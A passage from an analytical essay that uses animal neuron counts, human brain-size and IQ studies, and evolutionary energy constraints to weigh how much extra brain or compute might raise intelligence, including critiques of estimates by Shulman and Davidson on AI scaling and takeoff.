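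Both studies roughly support the premise. But the tests of self-control are easy for the best performers, and an animal that passes every trial can't score higher, however intelligent it is. There were also striking exceptions. The Asian elephant had the largest brain in MacLean's study but failed badly, as Herculano-Houzel recounts in Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*. In 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens did as well as chimpanzees on the tube test. According to *Bird brains*, they suggested that neuron counts might explain such results better than brain size.

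### A second brain design

Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues published those counts in the same year. Using the isotropic fractionator, they found that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* calculates from the same data that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, while mammals have about 0.26 neurons in the cortex for each one in the cerebellum. On those averages, a parrot has about three times as many forebrain neurons as a mammal with the same total number of neurons.

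Neurons in the bird pallium sit in clusters, with no equivalent of the six layers found in most of the mammalian cortex. Birds and mammals have evolved separately for about 300 million years. If neurons arranged so differently work equally well, the mammalian layout is not the only good one. Tegan McCaslin tested this in AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) by comparing two parrots with two monkeys that had similar numbers of neurons.

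| Animal | Brain mass (g) | Neurons (billions) | Neurons per gram (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel monkey | 30.2 | 3.2 | 106 |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 20.7 | 3.1 | 150 |
| Owl monkey | 15.7 | 1.5 | 96 |
| Grey parrot | 8.8 | 1.6 | 182 |

Few laboratory tests have included both parrots and monkeys, so McCaslin collected published reports of how each animal and its close relatives behave in the wild. She summarized the reports and, where possible, hid which animals were birds. People then rated how cognitively complex each behaviour seemed, and how much each type of behaviour revealed about intelligence. The main survey used answers from 77 online workers, and an earlier version went to a panel of six that included Shulman and Christiano.

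When the scores were weighted by importance, the two animals with more neurons scored higher than the two with fewer, and neither the birds nor the monkeys had a consistent advantage. The monkeys scored about a point higher on finding their way and choosing shelter, and the birds scored slightly less than a point higher on social behaviour.

The advantage of the larger brains comes almost entirely from tool use, where the squirrel monkey and the macaw scored more than 3.5 points above the owl monkey and the grey parrot on a ten-point scale. McCaslin found no reports of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools, and counted that as an absence of tool use. But grey parrots can use tools in captivity, and few people have studied either species in the wild. For the other types of behaviour, the differences between the two monkeys and between the two parrots were not statistically significant.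 McCaslin also acknowledges that the raters were not experts, that nobody had checked the method against animals whose ranking is better known, and that four kinds of animal are too few for a firm conclusion.

Matching the animals by total neurons also complicates the comparison, because parrots have a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain than monkeys do. If forebrain neurons matter most, as Herculano-Houzel now argues, the parrots should have outperformed the monkeys they were matched with. They did not. Each forebrain neuron could contribute less in a parrot, neurons elsewhere could matter too, or the ratings could have been too crude to detect the difference.

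Even so, the wider evidence on birds makes it hard to believe that complex thought requires a primate-like cortex. Herculano-Houzel notes in *Embodied (Embrained?) Cognitive Evolution, at Last!* that crows and large parrots have about as many pallial neurons as macaques, and similar mental abilities. This is more useful to forecasters than another clever primate would be, because observer selection guarantees that people will find human intelligence on Earth, but not that they will find clever crows. A second success in a distant lineage is therefore evidence that evolution can produce a good design without extraordinary luck.

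The strength of the bird evidence depends on how independently the bird and mammal designs evolved. Birds and mammals inherited many of the same brain structures, and the main type of excitatory neuron in the mammalian cortex is also common in the bird pallium. *NSF Workshop Report*, a 2025 review of animal intelligence, adds that parts of the pallium that process the senses have something like layers and columns after all. The two designs may be different arrangements of the same inherited parts, which would be easier to evolve than a working brain from scratch twice. No bird has anywhere near as many neurons as a human, possibly because birds have to fly or because their design stops working well at larger sizes. So the bird evidence suggests that designs as good as a monkey's are not very rare, but it gives little indication of how many of them could be enlarged to human level.

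### The elephant

Before counting the neurons in an African elephant's brain, Herculano-Houzel calculated how many it would have if it scaled like a rodent's brain or like a primate's. It would have about 3 billion neurons in the cortex and 21 billion in the cerebellum under the rodent rule, and 62 billion and 159 billion under the primate rule. The actual figures were 5.6 billion and 251 billion, so the cortex was close to the rodent prediction and the cerebellum was far above both predictions.

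Herculano-Houzel writes in Nautilus that finding more neurons in the elephant brain than in the human brain would have disproved the idea that mental ability comes with the total number of neurons. The elephant did have more, so she narrowed her claim to the cortex. She had expected humans to lead there, so the revision was not entirely after the fact. But she had also expected neuron counts in the cortex, the cerebellum and the whole brain to predict ability equally well. The elephant result contradicts that only if elephants are less intelligent than people, which she assumed rather than measured. The assumption is surely right about language and technology. The elephant's low cortical count also comes from half of one animal's brain.

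Correcting for body size would not explain why elephants are less intelligent than people despite having larger brains. If the brain size needed for equal ability scales with body weight to the power of 0.27, and an elephant weighs 40 times as much as a person, as Shulman assumes, it would need a brain 2.7 times as large. Its brain of about 4.4 kilograms would then be equivalent to a human brain of 1.6 kilograms, which is still larger than average. So if a larger brain makes a species more intelligent, the effect must depend on what the brain contains.

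### Whales and dolphins

Whales are a harder test for Herculano-Houzel's argument because, by some estimates, they have more neurons than humans in the cortex itself. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) reported that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has more neocortical neurons than any other mammal studied until then. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, by Sam Ridgway and colleagues, later gave a higher figure for the killer whale, calculated by multiplying the thickness of the cortex by its surface area and by the average density of neurons in tissue samples.

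Herculano-Houzel's group had predicted far lower numbers. Whales descend from hoofed mammals, and Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues (2014), in *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, had counted the neurons of a pig, a giraffe and three antelopes. The giraffe's brain weighed 528 grams, nearly as much as a gorilla's, but its cortex had only 1.7 billion neurons, about a fifth of the gorilla estimate. If whales followed the same scaling rule, they would have only a few billion cortical neurons, even with their large brains.

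Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, tested this with the isotropic fractionator. They found 3.2 billion neurons in the cortex of a minke whale. An earlier study, based on tissue sections from five animals, had estimated 12.8 billion. Like the elephant, the whale had most of its neurons in the cerebellum, 54 of 57 billion.

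| Species | Cortical neurons estimated from tissue sections (billions) | Counted with the isotropic fractionator (billions) | Predicted from hoofed mammals (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killer whale | 43.1 | – | 4.7 |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 37.2 | – | about 3 |
| Short-finned pilot whale | – | 11.8 (disputed) | 3.0 |
| Harbour porpoise | 15 | – | 2.2 |
| Minke whale | 12.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame the high estimates on sparse sampling. The earlier minke study examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 sections and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. The criticism is fair, but sparse sampling probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Small samples scatter results in both directions, and chance alone would typically put a count of 215 off by about 7 per cent. Sampling mostly from dense areas wouldn't fully account for it either, because the densest of the 148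 blocks in the new study had 4,510 neurons per milligram of grey matter, while the older total implies an average of about 11,300.

The two methods may therefore count different cells as neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues point out that their count of other cells, 133 billion, is reasonably close to the earlier estimate of 98 billion, given that theirs includes the cells of blood vessels. But if their stain had missed 9.6 billion neurons, these would make up only 7 per cent of the 133 billion, so the agreement can't rule out the error. Better support for the low count is that it was close to the group's prediction from hoofed mammals. The group also kept the left half of the same brain, and a thorough count of sections from it would show whether the difference came from the method or the animal.

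For dolphins and other toothed whales, the question is still open. *Do the Large Cetacean Brains Deny the "Human Advantage" in the Cerebral Cortex?* (2026), a blog post, points to Avelino-de-Souza's 2018 dissertation, which used the isotropic fractionator and still got 11.8 billion cortical neurons for a short-finned pilot whale. Herculano-Houzel replied by email that the brain had been in preservative for a very long time, so the group could count nuclei but couldn't tell what fraction were neurons. She said they now had a better specimen from a beluga.

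If the beluga has 3 billion cortical neurons, whales would fall between monkeys and great apes and would no longer be evidence against her view. If the count were above the human 16 billion, she would have to argue either that whales are more intelligent than people or that their neurons contribute less to intelligence. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues had used the high whale counts against her, but withdrew that argument in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) because of the minke result. They still regard neuron counts as a noisy guide to intelligence.

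### How densely neurons are packed

Neurons might also differ in what they contribute. In a review quoted in *Neurons And Intelligence*, Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth propose that intelligence among mammals fits best with a combination of how many neurons the cortex has, how closely they are packed and how fast their fibres carry signals. Close packing matters because signals take longer to travel farther. The human cortex, including its white matter, has about 8.6 times as many neurons per gram as the minke whale's. Neighbouring neurons are therefore about twice as far apart in the whale (the cube root of 8.6), and at the same conduction speed a signal takes about twice as long to travel between them.

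The proposal would help explain why crows do so well with small brains and why whales may not benefit fully from their large ones. It also fits humans, since primates gained neurons without spreading them out as much as other mammals did. But with several traits to combine and few well-tested species, it is easy to find a combination that matches the expected ranking of species, especially when that ranking is based partly on impressions.

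There are other reasons to doubt that every neuron adds equally to intelligence. Neurons in the minke whale's cortex have shorter, less branched dendrites and fewer spines than a giraffe's, so each probably receives less information. All of the whale's cortical neurons also contain a protein associated with producing heat, compared with only about a third in its hoofed relatives. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suggest that keeping warm in cold water may leave less energy for processing signals.

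### What a trend across species can measure

A test can measure different things in different animals. The elephant could have failed the self-control test because it had no interest in the food, even if its self-control was good. The choice of test also affects how much brain size seems to matter. *The lemur baseline* gave three species of lemur the tests that Herrmann and colleagues had used on apes and children. The lemurs did worse than monkeys and apes on the physical tasks but about as well on the social ones, despite having much smaller brains than apes.

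Shared ancestry is a problem here too. If four kinds of great ape have larger brains than monkeys and do better on tests, they may have inherited both traits from one ancestor, which would make them closer to one independent case than four. MacLean's group corrected for ancestry but used brain volume, not neuron counts. Caspar and colleagues know of only one study of intelligence that used measured neuron counts and corrected for ancestry. In that study, Daniel Sol and colleagues found that bird species with more neurons in the pallium more often invent new ways of feeding in the wild.

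Neuron number is also hard to separate from the other traits that come with a large body, such as a longer life and a longer childhood. Caspar and colleagues calculate that body mass accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among primates. A study therefore needs about ten times as many species to isolate the effect of neuron number as it would if neuron number and body mass were unrelated.

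Even with a perfect trend across species, an AI developer might not be able to predict the effect of enlarging one system. Suppose species with twice as many neurons score ten points higher on some test, but three of those points come from longer childhoods and four from better wiring that evolved alongside the extra neurons. Doubling the neurons alone would then add only three points. Another problem is that tests can rank species, but nobody knows whether the step from a monkey to an ape is larger or smaller than the step from an ape to a human. The comparison therefore can't show whether each additional neuron adds more or less intelligence than the one before.

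Comparing members of the same species removes many of these differences, but the results are mixed. *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* notes that female guppies bred for larger brains have more neurons. Caspar and colleagues count the guppies as evidence that extra neurons improve performance, but report that a study of laboratory mice found no such effect. Herculano-Houzel warns against expecting comparisons within a species to agree with comparisons between species. Individuals of one species differ much less in neuron number than species do, and experience can easily hide a small effect. Among mice, heavier brains don't reliably have more neurons.

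The guppy experiments come closest to what a forecaster would want, because the breeders enlarged the brain while leaving the rest of the animal much the same. But brain size differed between the lines by only about 10%, and selecting for larger brains could also have changed their wiring. Nobody has tripled the number of neurons in an animal's brain and then tested what the animal could learn.

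## How much intelligence a larger brain buys among people

Differences among people offer a rough substitute for that experiment, because brain size varies while the species, the length of childhood and much of the culture stay the same. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) analysed scans of 20,327 British adults and found an average brain volume of 1,168 ml, excluding fluid. The standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, was 111 ml, or 9.5 per cent of the average. On IQ tests one SD is 15 points, and about two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average.

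### The correlation with test scores

The first study to compare brain size on scans with IQ in healthy people appeared in 1991 and found a correlation of 0.51 in men. At that correlation, men whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average should score about half a standard deviation higher, or 7 to 8 IQ points. But the study had only 20 men, and the estimate fell as evidence accumulated. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) cites pooled correlations of 0.33 from 1,530 people in 2005 and 0.24 from 6,778 people in 2015. Its own analysis pooled 194 samples with 26,764 people and found a correlation of 0.23, or 0.24 for healthy people alone.

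Selective publication explains some of the decline. In the 2015 data, the correlation was 0.30 in published results but 0.17 in unpublished ones (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2018, *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*). The estimate also depends on how researchers pool the studies. When Pietschnig's group tried 432 reasonable combinations of participants, tests and statistical methods, the correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three-quarters of the results were 0.26 or lower.

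Some researchers think the true correlation is higher because crude tests measure intelligence poorly. Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates argued in 2017 that the best tests would show a correlation of about 0.40. In the 2022 data, the correlation among healthy people was higher for those who took the best tests (0.31) than for those who took good ones (0.19). But it did not rise steadily with test quality, since the crudest tests, used in only seven samples, gave 0.33.

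The two largest single studies used volunteers from UK Biobank, a British health project. Nave and colleagues analysed 13,608 people who had taken a two-minute, 13-question reasoning test. They published their plan before running the analysis, so they could not pick a method to suit the result. The correlation between brain size and test score was 0.19 after they accounted for age, sex, height and genetic ancestry. The same person's scores varied considerably between sittings, and correcting for that noise raised the correlation to as much as 0.25. Cox and colleagues combined up to four tests in 18,426 people and found a correlation of 0.276.

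These studies are not fully independent, because both used UK Biobank and the 2022 analysis included more than 8,000 of its volunteers. Biobank's volunteers were all over 40, nearly all of European descent, and better off than the average Briton. Ageing could have contributed to the correlation, since brains shrink and scores decline in old age, but Pietschnig and colleagues found the same correlation of 0.24 in children and adults. A correlation of about 0.25 is therefore a reasonable estimate.

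With a correlation of 0.24, brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores, so most of the differences between people are due to something other than overall brain size. If everyone had exactly the same brain volume, the SD of IQ would fall only from 15 points to about 14.6. People with an IQ of 145 would, on average, have brains only about 7 per cent larger than the population mean.

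### Whether the larger brain is the cause

A child from a prosperous family may eat better and grow a larger brain, but may also attend a better school, and the school could explain the higher test score. Comparing siblings removes most such differences between families. In *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (2019), Lee, McGue and colleagues compared siblings in a sample of 1,022 people from an American brain-scanning project. After correcting for measurement error, they found a correlation of 0.18 between brain volume and intelligence within families. In a second sample of 2,698 people, using head circumference instead of brain volume, the correlation was 0.19. Earlier sibling studies had found no such correlation, but each had fewer than 100 people.

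With a correlation of 0.18, the sibling with the larger brain would be the more able one about 56 per cent of the time. This correlation is weak, but not much weaker than the correlation among unrelated people, so differences between families probably explain only a modest part of that correlation. But siblings can still differ in the illnesses they have had or in what they choose to learn, and learning may change the brain.

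Genetic studies can test some of these alternatives. In *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020) searched for DNA variants linked to brain volume in 47,316 people and compared them with results on intelligence from 269,867 people. The genetic correlation, which measures how far the same variants influence both traits, was 0.24, so the traits share only about 6 per cent of their genetic variation. Lee's group found a higher genetic correlation, 0.41, between the volume inside the skull and years of education, which still means only about 17 per cent is shared.

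Lee and Morris (2025) explain in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence with Genetic Methods* how such data can also show which trait influences the other. If larger brains make people more intelligent, a variant that enlarges the brain should usually raise intelligence too. A variant that raises intelligence need not enlarge the brain, because it might improve synapses instead. The data fit this pattern. All 24 of the variants most strongly linked to larger brains in Jansen's study went with higher intelligence, but only 151 of the 243 variants most strongly linked to higher intelligence went with larger brains.

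Mendelian randomization, another genetic method, gave a less clear answer. It treats the genes a person happens to inherit as a natural experiment, much like random assignment in a drug trial. Jansen and colleagues used it and found that brain volume affects intelligence and that intelligence affects brain volume by almost the same amount. The method can mislead if a variant affects the two traits separately, which is a real possibility here because many of the shared genes regulate cell growth. A 2021 study, *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length*, provides some evidence against reverse causation. It found that genes for a larger head in infancy are associated with higher intelligence, and schooling cannot have enlarged an infant's head.

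Lee and Morris conclude that the link between brain volume and intelligence is "probably causal", but add that the one-sided pattern weakens in larger genetic studies. They suggest that volume may be a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain critical regions. That seems a fair reading, and it would mean that extra tissue helps only if it brings more of whatever volume is a proxy for.

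Comparing men and women supports this caution. Men's brains are on average about 1.41 SD larger than women's, so a correlation of 0.25 would predict a male advantage of about 5 IQ points. But Cox and colleagues note that studies find little or no difference in average intelligence. Other features of women's brains may compensate for their smaller size, such as the thicker cortex that Nave and colleagues mention.

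Researchers also disagree about whether brain size correlates equally strongly with intelligence in both sexes. Cox's group found no significant difference, whereas the 2022 study *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* found a stronger correlation in women, including in UK Biobank. Size could still matter within each sex, but one group can evidently have considerably more brain volume than another without the higher scores that the correlation predicts.

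### Shulman's estimate for a doubled brain

In the interview with Patel, Shulman used these correlations to estimate the effect of a much larger brain. He took the SD of brain size as 10 per cent, counted a doubling as about eight SDs, and multiplied by a correlation of 0.25 to get two SDs of cognitive ability, or 30 IQ points.

His figure of eight SDs falls between the results of two ways of counting how many 10 per cent steps it takes to double the brain's volume. If each step adds 10 per cent of the original volume, doubling takes ten steps and predicts a gain of 2.5 SD in intelligence. If each step multiplies the volume by 1.1, doubling takes about 7.3 steps and predicts a gain of 1.8 SD. Nobody knows which is right, because the two methods hardly differ over the range of ordinary brains.

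Nave's data allow a check using millilitres instead of SDs of brain size. Each extra 100 ml of grey and white matter was associated with a score 0.17 SD higher on the reasoning test. At that rate, another 1,168 ml would add 2.0 SD, or as much as 2.6 SD after correcting for noise in the test.

The table shows how the prediction changes with the correlation, using Shulman's SD of 10 per cent throughout. It also gives the prediction from the same slope for a brain cut to a third of its size, roughly the size of a chimpanzee's.

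| Correlation | Doubled brain, by ratio (IQ points) | Doubled brain, by volume | One-third brain, by ratio | One-third brain, by volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (Lee and colleagues, siblings) | +20 | +27 | −31 | −18 |
| 0.24 (Pietschnig and colleagues) | +26 | +36 | −41 | −24 |
| 0.276 (Cox and colleagues) | +30 | +41 | −48 | −28 |
| 0.40 (Gignac and Bates) | +44 | +60 | −69 | −40 |

In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Shulman put the correlation higher, at 0.3 to 0.4 after correcting for test error, which would make the gain from doubling brain size 33 to 60 IQ points. His estimate may also be too low because the 10 per cent SD includes the difference between men and women. Within one sex the SD is closer to 8 per cent, so doubling covers more SDs. With the correlation of 0.26 that Pietschnig and colleagues report for each sex, the gain would be 2.3 to 3.3 SDs. The sibling result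 suggests a smaller gain, so two SDs is a reasonable middle figure if the relationship is causal and stays the same far outside the measured range.

A gain of two SDs would take an average person to about the 98th percentile, which roughly one person in 44 already reaches with a brain of ordinary size. For one person, that is a modest gain from doubling the amount of brain tissue. But if everyone gained two SDs, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from about one in 740 to one in six. That increase would matter a great deal to an AI developer who could copy the improved system.

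### Cutting the brain to a third

Shulman's correlation of 0.25 predicts that a person with a chimpanzee-sized brain would lose 25 IQ points counting by volume, or 43 counting by ratio, leaving an IQ of about 75 or 57. Most people with scores like these can hold a conversation, and many do paid work, whereas Viki the chimpanzee managed only a few words. No IQ scale covers both species, so the gap between chimpanzees and these people can't be stated in points, but it is clearly very large.

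Brain size may matter more between species than among people. Humans have far more cortical neurons than chimpanzees, but a person with a larger brain may not reliably have more neurons than one with a smaller brain. Suppose that only neuron number matters, and that it correlates at 0.5 with brain volume. A correlation of 0.25 between volume and intelligence would then imply a correlation of 0.5 between neuron number and intelligence. If neuron number also has an SD of 10 per cent, a threefold reduction counted by ratio would lower IQ by 86 points instead of 43. That could account for much of the gap, and it would mean that Shulman's estimate is too low for an AI developer who can add working parts directly. However, no one has measured neuron number and intelligence in the same large group of people, so the correlation between neuron number and volume and the SD of neuron number are both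 guesses.

Other changes in the brain could explain the shortfall. All humans have SRGAP2C, a gene that alters synapses, so it contributes to the difference between humans and chimpanzees but not to differences among people. The same is true of any other change that all humans share, such as a longer childhood or a stronger urge to copy others. *Homo floresiensis* made tools with an ape-sized brain, which also suggests that the human line had gained something besides brain volume.

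Culture could also explain part of it. Everyone in these studies grew up with language and schooling, so the correlation measures only what extra brain volume adds for people who already have both. If a brain can be too limited to learn a language at all, ability could fall gradually with brain size until that threshold and then sharply, and these studies wouldn't detect the sharp drop.

The extrapolation may also be invalid regardless of the biology. About 95 per cent of brains are within 20 per cent of the average volume, and Nave and colleagues found that the relationship between brain volume and intelligence seemed to weaken or disappear at the extremes. IQ is also a poor scale for such large differences. It ranks people against one another and has no natural unit, so it isn't useful to describe a chimpanzee as a certain number of SDs below the human average.

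The shortfall is therefore weak evidence for the reorganization account, since shared changes in the brain are only one of several good explanations. It is a more serious problem for Shulman's estimate, because if a line fitted to living people fails badly for a brain a third as large, there is little reason to trust it for one twice as large. The gain from doubling brain size could be well above two SDs, as it would be if neuron number were the real cause, or well below if people's brains are already near the best size for their design.

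### Davidson's estimate of the computing gap

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, also used differences among people in his 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He wanted to know how much more computing power it takes to train an AI that can do every job than one that can do 20 per cent of them, weighted by economic value. A small gap would mean a fast takeoff, because developers would cross it quickly.

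As Astral Codex Ten summarizes the argument, people of low ability can do perhaps 20 per cent of jobs, and the most able people can do the hardest ones. Judging by brain size and neuron number, the two groups differ in computing power by less than a factor of ten. If AI systems were similar, a less than tenfold increase in computing power would take them from the first level to the second.

Davidson gave this comparison limited weight because AI abilities did not line up with a human scale. AI systems in 2023 could write essays with better spelling than many people, yet seemed far from doing 20 per cent of jobs. GPT-4 used about 100 times as much computing power as GPT-3, and the step from doing 20 per cent of jobs to doing all of them looked larger than the step between those two models. His highest estimate came from the gap between existing systems and an earlier forecast of what human-level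 AI would need. He settled on a range of one to nine tenfold increases, with the most weight around four.

The human comparison is also flawed because brain size explains little of the difference in ability between people. People two SDs above average in brain size have brains only 1.5 times as large as people two SDs below, but a developer who could change only size would need a much larger increase to raise ability by four SDs. At a correlation of 0.24, that gain takes 16.7 SDs of brain size, or a brain about 4.9 times as large if each SD multiplies size by the same ratio. If training data has to grow in proportion to a model's size, the computing power needed rises with the square of the size, or about 24-fold. With the sibling correlation of 0.18, it rises about 69-fold.

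Used this way, human variation suggests a gap of between one and two tenfold increases, rather than less than one. That is near the bottom of Davidson's range. He expected about one tenfold increase a year, and at that pace developers would cross the gap in under two years. His central estimate was a gap of four tenfold increases, which he expected to take about three years because AI systems would speed up the research along the way.

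Davidson's later work relies less on such comparisons. In 2025, he and Daniel Eth asked whether AI systems that do AI research could keep improving software without more chips. The answer depends on how quickly research gets harder. For the computing gap, developers can now measure how much extra training improves an AI system, which is better evidence than the size of people's brains.

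## What kept brains from growing larger or sooner

If a larger brain brings some extra intelligence, something must have kept most animals' brains small. Shulman thinks a larger brain usually left an animal with fewer offspring. Yudkowsky thinks extra brain tissue was of limited use until better algorithms evolved. A third possibility is that each addition to a brain adds less ability than the one before. AI developers avoid most of the biological drawbacks of a larger brain, but a shortage of good algorithms or diminishing returns could hold them back too.

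### Feeding a large brain

The adult human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. According to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, a brain's energy use rises in direct proportion to its number of neurons, so tripling the neurons triples the energy needed. The energy needs of a whole body rise more slowly, in proportion to body mass raised to the power of about 0.75, so tripling an animal's mass raises its needs only about 2.3 times.

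Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, conclude that great apes could not eat enough raw food in a day to support both a large body and a large number of neurons. In their model, the energy a primate gains per hour of feeding rises as its body mass to the power of 0.526. Doubling body mass would then increase hourly intake by 44 per cent but the body's energy needs by 68 per cent, so the animal would have to feed for about 17 per cent longer. A very large ape would have little time left to eat the additional food that more neurons would require. They conclude that early *Homo* probably escaped this limit by cooking.

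*First Bites*, a review of infant feeding, cites an estimate that people on an ape-like raw diet would have to eat for 12 hours a day, whereas they now eat for about one. If the brain uses a fifth of the body's energy, 2.4 of those 12 hours would go to feeding it. A brain with a third as many neurons would need 0.8 hours, so tripling the neurons on a raw diet would have added about 1.6 hours of feeding a day. But comparing 12 hours with one probably exaggerates the benefit of cooking, because the one hour presumably leaves out the time people spend gathering, hunting and preparing food.

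Critics object mainly to the estimate of hourly intake. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* points out that the estimate comes from only ten primate species, which eat mostly plants, and doesn't account for the meat and fat that early humans may have eaten. National Geographic adds that gorillas need a long time to feed partly because they eat so many leaves. These are good objections to the claim that cooking was necessary, but much weaker ones to the idea that food limited brain size, since meat, tools and cooking would all have raised the energy gained per hour.

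### Birth and childhood

A large head makes birth dangerous for a mother who walks upright, but the brain can do much of its growing after birth. Cofran, Hurst and Hawks (2026) note in *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* that human newborns have brains about as large as those of adult chimpanzees and gorillas, so roughly 70 per cent of the adult volume is added after birth. Hofman (2014) considers birth unlikely to limit brain size because of this later growth (*Evolution of the human brain*).

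Brain growth after birth moves the burden to childhood. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* found that the brain's use of glucose, its main fuel, was equivalent to 53 per cent of the energy the whole body uses at rest in newborn boys and 60 per cent in newborn girls, and peaked at about 66 per cent in childhood. Cofran and colleagues describe the slow growth of children's bodies as a tradeoff for this rapid brain growth. A long childhood also makes an animal more likely to die before it can breed, as in Shulman's mortality example.

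The maternal energy hypothesis holds that a mother's energy supply limits how large her offspring's brains can grow, and *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes it as well supported for apes and humans. Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik estimated that an ape mother could not raise enough young by herself if the species' adult brain exceeded about 700 ml. *Homo erectus* brains in Java and China averaged 959 ml. If the estimate is right, *Homo erectus* mothers must have had regular help from fathers, grandmothers or other members of the group. A change in how a species raises its young could therefore have made larger brains possible without any change in how those brains worked.

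### How quickly selection can enlarge a brain

Yudkowsky's argument relies on the claim that strong selection can change an organ's size quickly, and an experiment on guppies supports that claim. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) discusses the results of breeding these small fish for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the method. The researchers started with three groups of 75 pairs, let each pair breed, then killed the parents to weigh their brains. Offspring of the quarter of pairs with the largest brains for their body length founded one line, and offspring of the quarter with the smallest founded another. The researchers repeated the selection in later generations.

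After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9 per cent in relative brain size, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. By the fifth generation the difference was 15.4 per cent, and the large-brained fish had 11.9 per cent more neurons. The gap grew by an average of 4.5 percentage points per generation over the first two generations and about two over the next three, so the response to selection may have been slowing.

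Large-brained female fish did better on a learning task. The biologists Healy and Rowe disputed that larger brains were the reason, and Kotrschal and colleagues defended the result. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* later tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and found that brain size did not predict how the fish learned it. Larger brains seem to have helped with some kinds of learning, but the evidence that they made the fish more intelligent in general is weak.

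The evidence that larger brains have drawbacks is clearer. Bushwick reports in *Bigger Brains Come at a Cost* that large-brained guppies had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. A breeder can keep selecting such fish anyway, but in the wild larger brains would spread only if the fish's better learning made up for the lost offspring.

The guppies' smaller guts fit a 1995 proposal by Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler that human ancestors saved energy on digestion and used it for their brains. But Aiello was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies. She told National Geographic, in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, that she wanted the experiment repeated in mammals such as mice. A study of 100 mammal species found no link between brain size and gut size, according to Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*. Different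 animals probably get the energy for larger brains in different ways.

Hominin brains grew far more slowly than the guppies' did. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, analysed 233 skulls from the past 3.2 million years, a span of about 128,000 generations at 25 years each. Gingerich measured growth on a logarithmic scale because a 50 ml difference is proportionally larger in a small brain than in a large one. On that scale, the SD among living people is about 0.10, so a threefold enlargement (ln 3, or 1.10) equals 11 SDs. Spread over 128,000 generations, the average growth was less than 0.0001 SD per generation, or about 0.007 ml.

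The table shows how long a threefold enlargement would take at this rate and at three faster ones.

| Source of the rate | SDs per generation | Generations needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the hominin record | 0.0001 | 110,000 | 2.75 million |
| Hominin record, averaged over 100,000-year periods and smoothed | 0.003 | 3,700 | 92,000 |
| Hominin record, averaged over 100,000-year periods only | 0.009 | 1,200 | 31,000 |
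| Typical change in field studies of living animals | 0.15 | 73 | 1,800 |

The three faster rates are estimates of how much a population changes from one generation to the next, in either direction. Gingerich also got 0.15 from the individual skulls, but that figure probably includes dating errors and ordinary differences between individuals, since averaging reduces it so much. A population that kept changing by 0.15 SDs per generation in one direction for 73 generations would run into other problems. But even at the slowest of the three rates, brains could have tripled in under 100,000 years.

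Average selection for larger brains was very weak, according to a rule used by animal breeders. The rule says that a trait's change per generation equals the heritable share of its variation multiplied by how far the parents of the next generation differ from the population average. If half the variation in brain size is heritable, the parents' brains needed to be only about 0.00017 SD larger than average to produce this growth. That would happen if each extra SD of brain size, about 130 ml in living people, led to roughly one extra child for every 6,000. Such a small advantage is unlikely to have stayed constant for three million years. More likely, brains grew quickly at some times and stayed the same or shrank at others.

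This calculation concerns the net benefit of a larger brain, which can be small for several reasons. An extra standard deviation of brain size might add 5 per cent more offspring through better foraging but lose 4.98 per cent through hunger. Or it might have almost no drawbacks but also almost no benefits, because the brain lacked the algorithms to use it. Br ​ains would evolve to be larger at the same rate in both cases.

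If selection can change brain size so quickly, brains were probably close to the best size for their circumstances most of the time. If so, they grew slowly because the best size changed slowly. In the simple model used earlier to examine Yudkowsky's argument, that size can increase when algorithms improve, when intelligence becomes more useful, or when brain tissue needs fewer resources. Yudkowsky is right that selection could have enlarged the brain much sooner, but the delay does not show that better algorithms were the change that eventually favored larger brains.

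### When hominin brains grew

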